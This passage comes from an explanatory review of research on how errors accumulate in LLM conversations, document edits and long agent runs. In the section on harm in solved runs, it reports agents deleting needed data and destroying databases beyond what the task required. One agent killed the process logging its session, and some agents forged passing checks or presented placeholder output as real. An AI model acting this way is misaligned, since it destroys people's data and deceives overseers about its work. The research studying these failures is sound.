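A correct summary can also replace the whole history. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 100-turn conversations about topics such as budgets and warehouse stock. With the full history included, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary removed old mistakes, shortened the text and supplied the right answer so far, so the experiment doesn't show which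 change helped most. It also relied on a program that already had the correct state.

The failing conversations showed little sign that anything was wrong. The models' reasoning stayed much more coherent than it was accurate, and GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more similar in wording. Şenol found no measure of consistency or coherence that gave a reliable early warning across models.

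### When the error is also in the world

The running sum exists only in the conversation, so correcting the text corrects everything, but an agent's mistakes may also have changed a file, a database or a bank balance. For example, deleting the wrong date from the travel agent's history would not cancel the flight it has already bought.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using agents that filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over from that point. The new model got 50% of the next few outstanding entries right when the history was unchanged, but 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to say that the agent had entered the correct value and left the wrong one in the grid. It got 66%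 right when they left the mistake visible and added a note explaining it and giving the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was the same length but contained no information.

The note differed from the rewritten history in its honesty, but also in coming from the user, appearing at the end, and making clear that something still needed fixing. But a second experiment, on tasks in simulated everyday apps, changed only one message and the state of the database. When a change had really been made, the task completion rate was 49% after a message saying it had succeeded and 38% after a message saying it had failed. When the change was missing, the rates were 28% after the success message and 45% after the failure message.

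Self-conditioning is therefore a reason to hide old mistakes from an agent only if someone has also undone their effects. Undoing them isn't always possible and often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have sufficed in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

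### A million steps without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues, each model call worked from a history that was almost as short and correct as possible. In earlier tests, one model had to write out the whole solution. Models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but accuracy fell sharply beyond that. Here, each call passed on only its move and the resulting position of the disks, so the input was as short at step 900,000 as at step 1, and it contained no earlier mistakes as long as the votes had chosen correctly.

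Under these conditions the error rate barely changed as the puzzle got larger. Before starting the run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of moves, estimated how often each model went wrong, and used the estimates to choose the cheapest suitable model and the number of votes. These single-step tests could predict the full run because all of its steps were similar to the ones tested.

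Voting then scaled well to long runs. If each call is right 99% of the time and the whole run needs a 90% chance of success, a lead of two votes is enough for a thousand steps, four for a million, and five for a billion. But this works only if the steps are small. If one call had to make 1,000 moves at the same accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be fully correct, and the system would need an enormous number of replies before enough correct ones agreed.

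A few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long replies and badly formatted ones reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting had only a weak effect on the running sum, unlike in the Hanoi run, probably partly because the votes were based on different kinds of input. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, every vote in a turn was based on the same history, including the same mistakes, whereas each vote in the Hanoi run started from a short description of the current position.

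This method needs small steps, a compact description of the state after each one, and a way to recognize when two answers agree. Like the running sum, the puzzle run tested execution but not planning, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they let models divide up the problem and vote on the divisions, and they call the results promising. But a programmer fixing a bug often learns what to do next only from the result of the last attempt. Two correct fixes may also share almost no lines of code, so counting identical answers would not show that they agree.

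## The same work done in one turn and in many

In the running sum, a longer conversation also meant a longer sum. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) instead gave models the same task either in one message or spread over several. They split instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks into pieces. One school math problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs ready if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, can make 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

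GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted best and rewording it to suit the conversation. The tested model could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, and nobody told it that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so it could often try several times.

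Splitting an instruction into pieces might lose information or make it harder to understand. To check this, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. On average, models scored 95.1% as well on the list as on the original instruction, so the splitting itself did little harm.

The experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and six kinds of task, with ten runs of each instruction in each format. These are the average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested:

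| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 50 to 30 counts as 40%. Strong models lost about the same share of their scores as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, although written reasoning had helped models a lot with the running sum.

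In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. If each turn carried a fixed chance of error, the models should have been much less reliable over eight turns than over two.

Spreading a task over several turns doesn't always hurt performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole text. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas in the snowball problem, learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

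### Ability and reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it now does them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. They define *aptitude* as the score at the 90th percentile, which is close to the model's best result, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

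Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six of them every time and never solves the other four, it has lost aptitude. If it can still solve nine of them, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, it has become unreliable. The experiment mostly found unreliability. Splitting the instructions across turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%, and a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

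The aptitude measure can miss large drops in reliability, though. On a task marked right or wrong, two correct answers in ten runs are enough for a full score. A user would certainly notice if a model went from solving a problem every time to solving it twice in ten attempts, but the model's aptitude score would stay the same.

Making the models less random did not fix this. A model's *temperature* controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Lowering it from one to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model got the original instruction. When the instruction came in pieces, lowering the temperature to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user cut unreliability only from 41.0 points to 29.7. Even at zero, a model can respond differently to the same input, and one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

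### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues think much of the damage comes from models answering before they have enough information. To give a complete answer, a model has to guess whatever the user has not yet said. The guesses stay in the conversation, and the model tends to build on them even after the user supplies the real facts.

In one conversation, the user wanted to know the total calories in some pastries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, responded to the first message by describing four kinds of pastry that had nothing to do with the problem. It correctly interpreted the facts the user gave later, but by the fourth turn it was also updating figures for the pastries it had made up. Its final answer no longer addressed the original question. It gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, only half of the calculation, when the correct total was 85,000.

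An early answer may be right given what the model knows at the time, unlike the mistakes behind self-conditioning. Someone who has heard everything about Jay except the melting should say that he needs three hours. The difficulty is giving up that answer when the next message mentions the melting.

The timing of answers fits this explanation. On the coding and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they waited. But the researchers did not control when the models answered, and a model may be more likely to wait on problems that are easier for other reasons.

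Better evidence comes from a version in which the user ended the conversation by repeating everything said so far. GPT-4o then had all the information in one message, just as in the control. It averaged 76.6% on four of the tasks, up from 59.1% without the repetition but well below the 90.9% it scored when the conversation began with that message. The earlier conversation must account for most of the remaining difference, though some of its effect may be due to its length and not to the model's guesses. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the score only to 65.3%. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation with everything in one message.

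The models also left traces of earlier guesses in their work. Correct programs produced through a split conversation were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the original instruction.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) shows that training can remove much of the problem. It used examples to teach Llama 3.1 8B to hold off answering while information was missing, and also trained the model to answer on the last turn as it would have if given everything at once. Accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Because the training changed both when the model answered and what it answered, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from waiting.

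### Real users and newer models

The simulated user is the weakest part of the experiment. Real people seldom reveal exactly one fact per message, and someone who saw the answer "three hours" might well object that the model had forgotten about the melting, but the simulated user could only supply the next fact. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations are not natural, but they expect real ones to go worse, because real users may misunderstand the model, give up, or never mention something important. They checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or the grading software disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of them.

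Models also sometimes ask for clarification instead of rushing to answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used the same method with systems that look up documents before responding. These systems attempted an answer in about 44% of their responses and asked for clarification in 41%.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) takes its questions from real exchanges in which patients asked follow-up questions, instead of simulating users. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so unlike the split instructions, this comparison doesn't keep the task the same.

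More recent models still often fail to recover from a wrong answer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of requests in which later work depends on earlier work. When an agent's code failed its tests, the researchers told the agent either only that verification had failed or also which tests had failed. When told only that verification had failed, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of the failures and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 13%. When also told which tests had failed, they repaired 45% and 37%. Sending the less detailed message up to four times raised the repair rates to only 29% and 14%.

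Attempted repairs also sometimes added new errors, which the simple model with repair did not allow for. Naming the failing tests led both models to change more code, and in about 12% of rounds they broke a test that the code was supposed to keep passing. After the bare message, this happened in 7% of rounds for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Splitting a ledger and putting it back together

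In a second experiment, mistakes build up in a document instead of a conversation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of editing tasks in 52 professional fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, each with 5 to 10 possible edits.

One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model first splits the ledger into files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into a single ledger in chronological order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. The researchers can therefore score the work by comparing the two ledgers, without preparing a correct version of the split files.

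A *round trip* is an edit followed by another that reverses it, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. The researchers chained ten round trips together, for 20 edits in all. The model never saw the earlier sessions. Each time, it got only the current files, some related documents that it did not need, and the next instruction, so an old mistake could affect later work only if it remained in the files.

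Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that extracts the content of the texts and compares that, because an ordinary text comparison would exaggerate some changes and miss others. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score considerably.

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the average score was about 50 out of 100, meaning roughly half the content was missing or wrong. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter on average. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the score a model would have reached if every round trip had preserved the same share of the remaining content as the first.

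| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score predicted from the first 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | below 0.1 |

All 19 models did better than this prediction. One likely reason is that the damage was concentrated in the harder documents. Another is that most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so some edits were repeated. When the researchers repeated a single round trip ten times on a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 scored 87, compared with 67 when the edits varied. But the damage continued in the main setup, where GPT-5.4's score had fallen below 60 after 100 edits.

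Across the 19 models that Laban and colleagues tested, the ranking after two edits was nearly the same as the ranking after twenty, with a rank correlation of about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they stress that early results do not always predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, started almost level and ended 16 points apart. A short test was therefore a good way to choose between models, but a poor way to estimate how much of a document would survive after twenty edits.

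Unneeded documents and longer documents also lowered scores much more after many edits than after a few. Removing the unneeded documents improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 after twenty. In a separate test, each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered the same model's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after twenty. A developer who tested only the first round trip might reasonably conclude that neither factor mattered much.

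### A few large mistakes

Average scores declined smoothly, but the scores of individual documents usually did not. A model might complete several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip a *critical failure*, and these failures accounted for at least 80% of the total damage for every model. By the end, at least one critical failure had occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents, 55% of GPT-5.4's and 96% of GPT-4o's. The better models scored higher mostly because they made large mistakes later and less often.

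Weak and strong models also damaged documents in different ways. The researchers counted items such as ledger entries or ingredients before and after editing, to separate missing content from content that was present but wrong. Missing content made up 70 to 73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the rest was altered or invented. A wrong amount in an otherwise complete ledger is much easier to miss than the loss of half the entries.

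The models did best on Python code, where 17 of the 19 scored at least 98 after 20 edits, the level that Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegated work. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with structured and repetitive documents, such as database schemas, chess games and descriptions of molecules, than with recipes, fiction and other documents that are mostly prose. Edits that rearranged a whole document, like splitting the ledger, tended to go slightly worse than local changes to the text.

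### Does undoing an edit measure real work?

An accountant who splits a ledger by category rarely needs a model to merge it again, since the original file is still there. Half of the 20 edits are reversals of this kind, and the score does not distinguish damage done in the original edit from damage done in its reversal. A model that split the ledger perfectly but merged it badly would get a low score, even though it had done everything the accountant wanted.

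The method can also make models look better than they are, because a model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to undo. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated about 17% of edits as only partly complete. It rated 94% as at least attempted, so models rarely got good scores by returning the document unchanged. Round trips also exclude work that nobody can reverse exactly, such as summarizing a report or improving its style.

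*DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark of document editing, instead uses a program to check whether the final document matches what the user asked for. This is closer to what the accountant cares about, but someone has to specify the correct result for every task. Round trips avoid that work, which let Laban and colleagues cover so many fields and such long sequences of edits.

When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and for running Python, the models' final scores fell by about 6 points on average, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 71.5 to 68.3. The models could have used code to move the ledger entries without retyping them, but they often rewrote whole files instead, though GPT-5.4 used code much more than the older GPT-4.1 did. Using tools also gave them more text to process. The setup was basic, and a coding agent designed to check its own work could do considerably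 better.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of task success or user outcomes. It also states that current products can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. Laban told IT Brew, a technology news site, that the results do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of delegated jobs fail. Whether a job fails depends on which errors occur, since one wrong figure might ruin a tax return but a garbled comment in a file might not matter.

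The scores are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ended with 14.7 points, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, ended with 71.5. Developers have released stronger models since then, so today's losses are probably smaller.

How much checking helps depends on what the check looks for. An AI specialist interviewed by IT Brew suggested comparing word counts in documents that should not change. That would catch many of the deletions typical of weaker models, but it would miss a changed amount, which leaves the word count the same. For the Hack Club ledger, a program could compare the number of entries and the total for each category before and after every edit. This would catch most wrong amounts before the next session started from them, but it would miss a payment with the wrong date.

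## Where 2,518 recorded agent runs went wrong

The experiments described so far used tasks designed to make errors easy to count. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead studied 2,518 recorded runs on standard agent benchmarks and looked for the step where each run first went wrong.

In 565 of the runs, an agent had to fix bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench), averaging 28 steps. In 1,851, it had to complete tasks in a Linux terminal (TerminalBench), such as system administration or data processing, averaging 33 steps. In the other 102, it analyzed biological data (BixBench), averaging 10 steps. The longest runs had 200 steps. Rahman and colleagues call the terminal tasks "computer use", although the agents typed commands rather than clicking through graphical programs. The software and terminal agents used models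 from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so current agents probably fail less often.

### What counts as a mistake

A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. It has to change something or commit the agent to a decision, so reading a file is never a mistake. It has to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. And it has to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The *first mistake* is the earliest such step. A run can still succeed after a mistake if the agent later makes up for it.

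The trip agent made a first mistake when it read 5/6 as 6 May if, for example, it had already seen a conference web page with the date written out. Buying the museum ticket for 7 May might not count as a mistake, since it makes sense for somebody arriving on the 5th.

Two annotators independently searched each run for its first mistake. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. A third annotator settled the disagreements.

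For the software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues started from existing step-by-step labels and checked them. Most of these runs came from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators worked backward from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led there. *CodeTracer* also left out successful runs of fewer than ten steps, which removed many of the easiest successes. A smaller number of runs came from *TRAIL* (2025), a set of 148 annotated runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that TRAIL's annotators had been inconsistent about where they marked related errors.

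Where a run first went wrong also depends on the definition used. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. Human annotators labeled the same runs by marking the step whose correction would have saved the run. In 37 of 88 runs, the step that Wang and colleagues chose came earlier than the one the annotators marked.

### After the first mistake

The agent never solved the task in 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake. It never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%, and in 72.6% it kept going without correcting it, either by taking new actions or by declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call this combination the "failure signature" of long tasks, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs. The agent eventually noticed its mistake in most runs, usually because the environment had printed an error message. It noticed without an error message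 in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether the agents had noticed, and the researchers describe their findings on noticing and recovery as directional.

Many runs don't fit the pattern of one decisive mistake. In 343 runs, the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. In another 588, about 43% of all failures, the agent failed but the annotators found no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues think these failures build up gradually from several weak decisions. Some of these agents may instead have done nothing clearly wrong but never found the solution.

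Software and terminal agents differed so much that the overall figure of 69.5% describes neither group well. The last row of the table is calculated from the researchers' other figures.

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 565 | 1,851 |
| Runs with a labeled mistake | 259 | 829 |
| Solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved with no labeled mistake | about 77% | about 51% |

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway. Rahman and colleagues attribute this success to feedback. A failing test shows the agent that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair, even if the agent never identifies the original mistake. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed a mistake were at most two percentage points more likely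 to recover than agents that did not.

Better feedback is a plausible reason for the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the terminal tasks were also harder. Agents solved only about half of them even without a labeled mistake. Even so, a labeled mistake was associated with a much larger drop in success on terminal tasks, about 32 points compared with about 5 in software.

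Giving agents more steps helped only up to a point. In the runs that Li, Yao and colleagues collected, raising the limit from 40 to 100 steps increased Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 38.0% to 41.7% but left GPT-5's at 47.1%. Agents that had settled on a wrong explanation early often used the extra steps to repeat searches and edits. About 40% of the steps in failed runs achieved nothing useful, compared with 22% in successful ones.

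Recovery looks more common if one counts repaired errors instead of rescued runs. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. On a benchmark of browser and desktop tasks, the agents repaired 54.8% of their 1,202 errors without help, typically within two steps. On a second benchmark, which had only web tasks, they repaired 32.8% of their 201 errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Part of this difference may arise because agents are more likely both to repair their errors and to finish when the task is easy.

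Agents can repair many of their errors in a run that still fails. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or about 7.6 per run. The annotators held one error in each run responsible for the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. Another 7% were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

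### Root faults and inherited ones

Rahman and colleagues also sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into types. A *root* fault is a new error, while an *inherited* fault, which they call a "cascade", results from an earlier mistake. If a coding agent wrongly assumes that a library is installed, the assumption is a root fault, and the rejected commands that result are inherited faults.

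Errors in carrying out a step, such as invalid commands and repeated actions, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root faults. Reasoning errors, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses, made up 11%, and 69% of them were root faults. Reasoning and planning errors accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. A developer who worked on the most common kind of mistake would therefore spend much of the effort on symptoms.

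Still, errors in carrying out steps are so numerous that they account for more root faults than any other type, about 1,100 of some 3,200. That total works out to about three root faults for every run that contains a mistake. So although later mistakes often follow from earlier ones, a typical bad run goes wrong in more than one independent way.

The share of faults that were root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as we would expect if early errors cause later ones. A language model classified the faults from steps that people had already marked as wrong. A second model agreed with it reasonably well on which faults were root faults (kappa 0.64) but poorly on the most detailed categories (0.30), so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the ranking of individual types.

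### Failures that end quietly

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was not a mistake, so a reviewer who checked only that step would have missed the failure. Rahman and colleagues call these failures *silent* because the end of the run gives no sign of what went wrong.

The 84.1% is the share of failed runs whose last step was not itself an error, and it doesn't measure how often a user would be fooled. A failed run with no labeled mistake automatically counts as silent, and about 44% of the failures had none. Among failed runs with a labeled mistake, the share that ended on a correct step works out to a little over 70%. A correct step can also reveal a problem, such as when the agent runs a test and it fails.

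In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the typical gap between the error and its visible effect was two-thirds of the run. They also found a kind of silent failure that no agent was responsible for. In 26 of 58 runs of a multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that none of the agents had written.

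### Does one mistake cause the next?

The step-by-step labels show that mistakes cluster strongly. In software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A simple way to see what this does to long runs is a chain with two states, *correct* and *wrong*, in which the chance of an error depends only on the step before. In the long run, the share of wrong steps, *w*, has to satisfy

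*w* = 0.404 × *w* + 0.030 × (1 − *w*),

because each wrong step follows either a wrong step or a correct one. Solving this for the software runs gives *w* = 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%.

In the chain, a run of 30 steps, close to the average length, has a 0.97³⁰, or 40%, chance of staying in the correct state throughout and so having no mistakes. If the same 4.8% error rate applied independently to every step, the chance would be 0.952³⁰, or 23%. Both versions average about 1.4 wrong steps per run, but in the chain they occur in fewer runs. Runs with any mistakes average about 2.4 in the chain, compared with 1.9 if errors were independent.

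Hard tasks alone could produce these numbers, even if no mistake made the next one more likely. Suppose 12% of software tasks are so hard that the agent gets 40.4% of steps wrong, regardless of what happened before, and the other 88% are so easy that it never makes a mistake. Every wrong step then comes from a hard task, so the step after it is wrong 40.4% of the time. Most correct steps come from easy tasks, so the error rate after a correct step is only 3.0%. Both rates match the observed figures.

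One can compare these explanations by the number of runs without a mistake.

| Share with no mistake | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 30 steps | 23% | 3% |
| Two-state chain, 30 steps | 40% | 20% |
| Mistakes only on hard tasks, 30 steps | 88% | 81% |
| Actual runs | 54% | 55% |

The actual share lies between the predictions of the chain and the extreme version of the hard-task explanation. Some of the gap from the chain's prediction arises because run lengths vary, and short runs are more likely to be free of mistakes. But the gap for terminal tasks is large, which suggests that tasks or agents differed considerably, while the chain assumes that every run has the same chances.

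The labels may also exaggerate the clustering, because an annotator who traces a failure back through the decisions that led to it will tend to mark connected steps, and neighboring steps are often connected.

Stronger evidence that errors cause errors comes from experiments that change the history but keep the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. In 21,238 continuations, models carried the error forward 27.8% of the time and explicitly corrected it 26.9% of the time. In the rest, they worked around it without comment. They carried the error forward in 5 to 8% of cases on school math and 32 to 44% on a set of harder reasoning problems. This suggests that difficulty and causation are hard to separate partly because mistakes do more damage on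 tasks the model already finds difficult. However, these continuations were single answers, not agent runs.

### Harm in runs that count as solved

A benchmark usually checks only whether the task is done, not what else the agent did. In one terminal run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built successfully, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

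Rahman and colleagues had language models search all the runs for unsafe actions of this kind. The main model found 65, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. It classified all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Many happened late in long runs, when an agent was trying to free up resources, and one agent killed the process recording its session.

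Most of the 65 actions occurred outside successful runs. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 successful runs (about 0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. The terminal tasks ran in isolated test environments, but even a 0.3% rate would matter to a company that let agents complete thousands of tasks on its own systems, and a benchmark score would not show it.

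The step labels would not have been enough to find these actions either. In 54% of cases, the annotators had marked the harmful step as correct. This could happen because they were judging whether the step helped or hurt the task, and deleting someone's experiment can help if the task is to free up disk space. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of them.

Some agents also faked their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often on open-ended, scientific tasks with no automatic test to expose it. Li, Yao and colleagues saw similar behavior on tasks that none of their five models could solve, where agents often presented invented evidence or placeholder output as real.

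### Can a model find the mistake?

People can't read every step of thousands of long runs, so developers increasingly ask language models to judge them. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete runs and asked which step contained the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of the faulty runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only 7.2%. GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. The models often came close, though. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 49% of software runs. It also found the exact step in 63% of the biology runs, which were much shorter.

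The models were also poor at deciding whether a run contained any mistake, which should be easier. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but it also flagged about 55% of the runs without a mistake, judging by its other figures. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs. Rahman and colleagues scored the models by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed failures. GPT-5.5 did best with 69.9, but flagging every run would have scored 67.5, because about half of the runs were faulty.

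Qi and colleagues got similar results with a different set of failed runs. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, the best of the seven models they tested found the step that caused the failure 17.4% of the time. Their own system, which tracks each error through the run and checks whether the agent repaired it, found the step 24.4% of the time. Developers have since released stronger models than those in either study.

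In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the first error in 65.8% of runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1,000 runs in AgentProcessBench averaged between eight and nine steps, and judges also got credit for recognizing that a run had no errors, which Rahman and colleagues tested separately.

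AgentProcessBench also has a third label for steps that neither help nor hurt, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing. Judges found these steps the hardest to recognize. Once an agent makes an error, the benchmark counts every later step that depends on it as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, the museum ticket for 7 May would be an error. The rule makes labeling more consistent, but it also makes wrong steps cluster by definition, so the labels cannot show whether one mistake makes new ones more likely.

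Fan and colleagues found another problem with judging agents by their individual steps. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models that produced the runs, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to judge each step of a run. They first trained it on written analyses that agreed with the human labels, and then used reinforcement learning on the same runs. The reward for a faulty run was based mainly on the share of correct steps that Scout approved, multiplied by the share of mistakes that it flagged. If the researchers had averaged the two shares instead, Scout could have earned half the reward by approving everything. On runs not used in training, Scout located the first mistake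 better than the much larger models did.

Scout was also useful for choosing between several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of tasks in a single attempt. Success rose to 90.2% when Scout chose the most promising of about five attempts, and to 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. This benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.6%, compared with 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash chose and 78.0% when Scout chose. On the biology tasks, which Scout was not trained on, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

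A diagnosis can also help an agent do better on its next attempt. When Qi and colleagues turned their system's diagnosis of a failed run into advice and had the agent repeat the task, success rose by 10.8% on average. Both methods need at least one finished run, which is fine when an agent is fixing a bug in a copy of the code, but too late when it has already paid for a flight or deleted the only copy of an experiment. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could flag errors while a run is in progress, but they tested it only on completed runs.

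## METR's measurements of success against task length

Labeling the steps of a run takes a lot of human work, and people can disagree about the labels. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, records only whether an agent completes each task, and measures how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and an agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's chart of time horizons has become one of the best-known measures of AI progress, and its data have also contributed to a dispute about whether and how errors compound.

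### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two.
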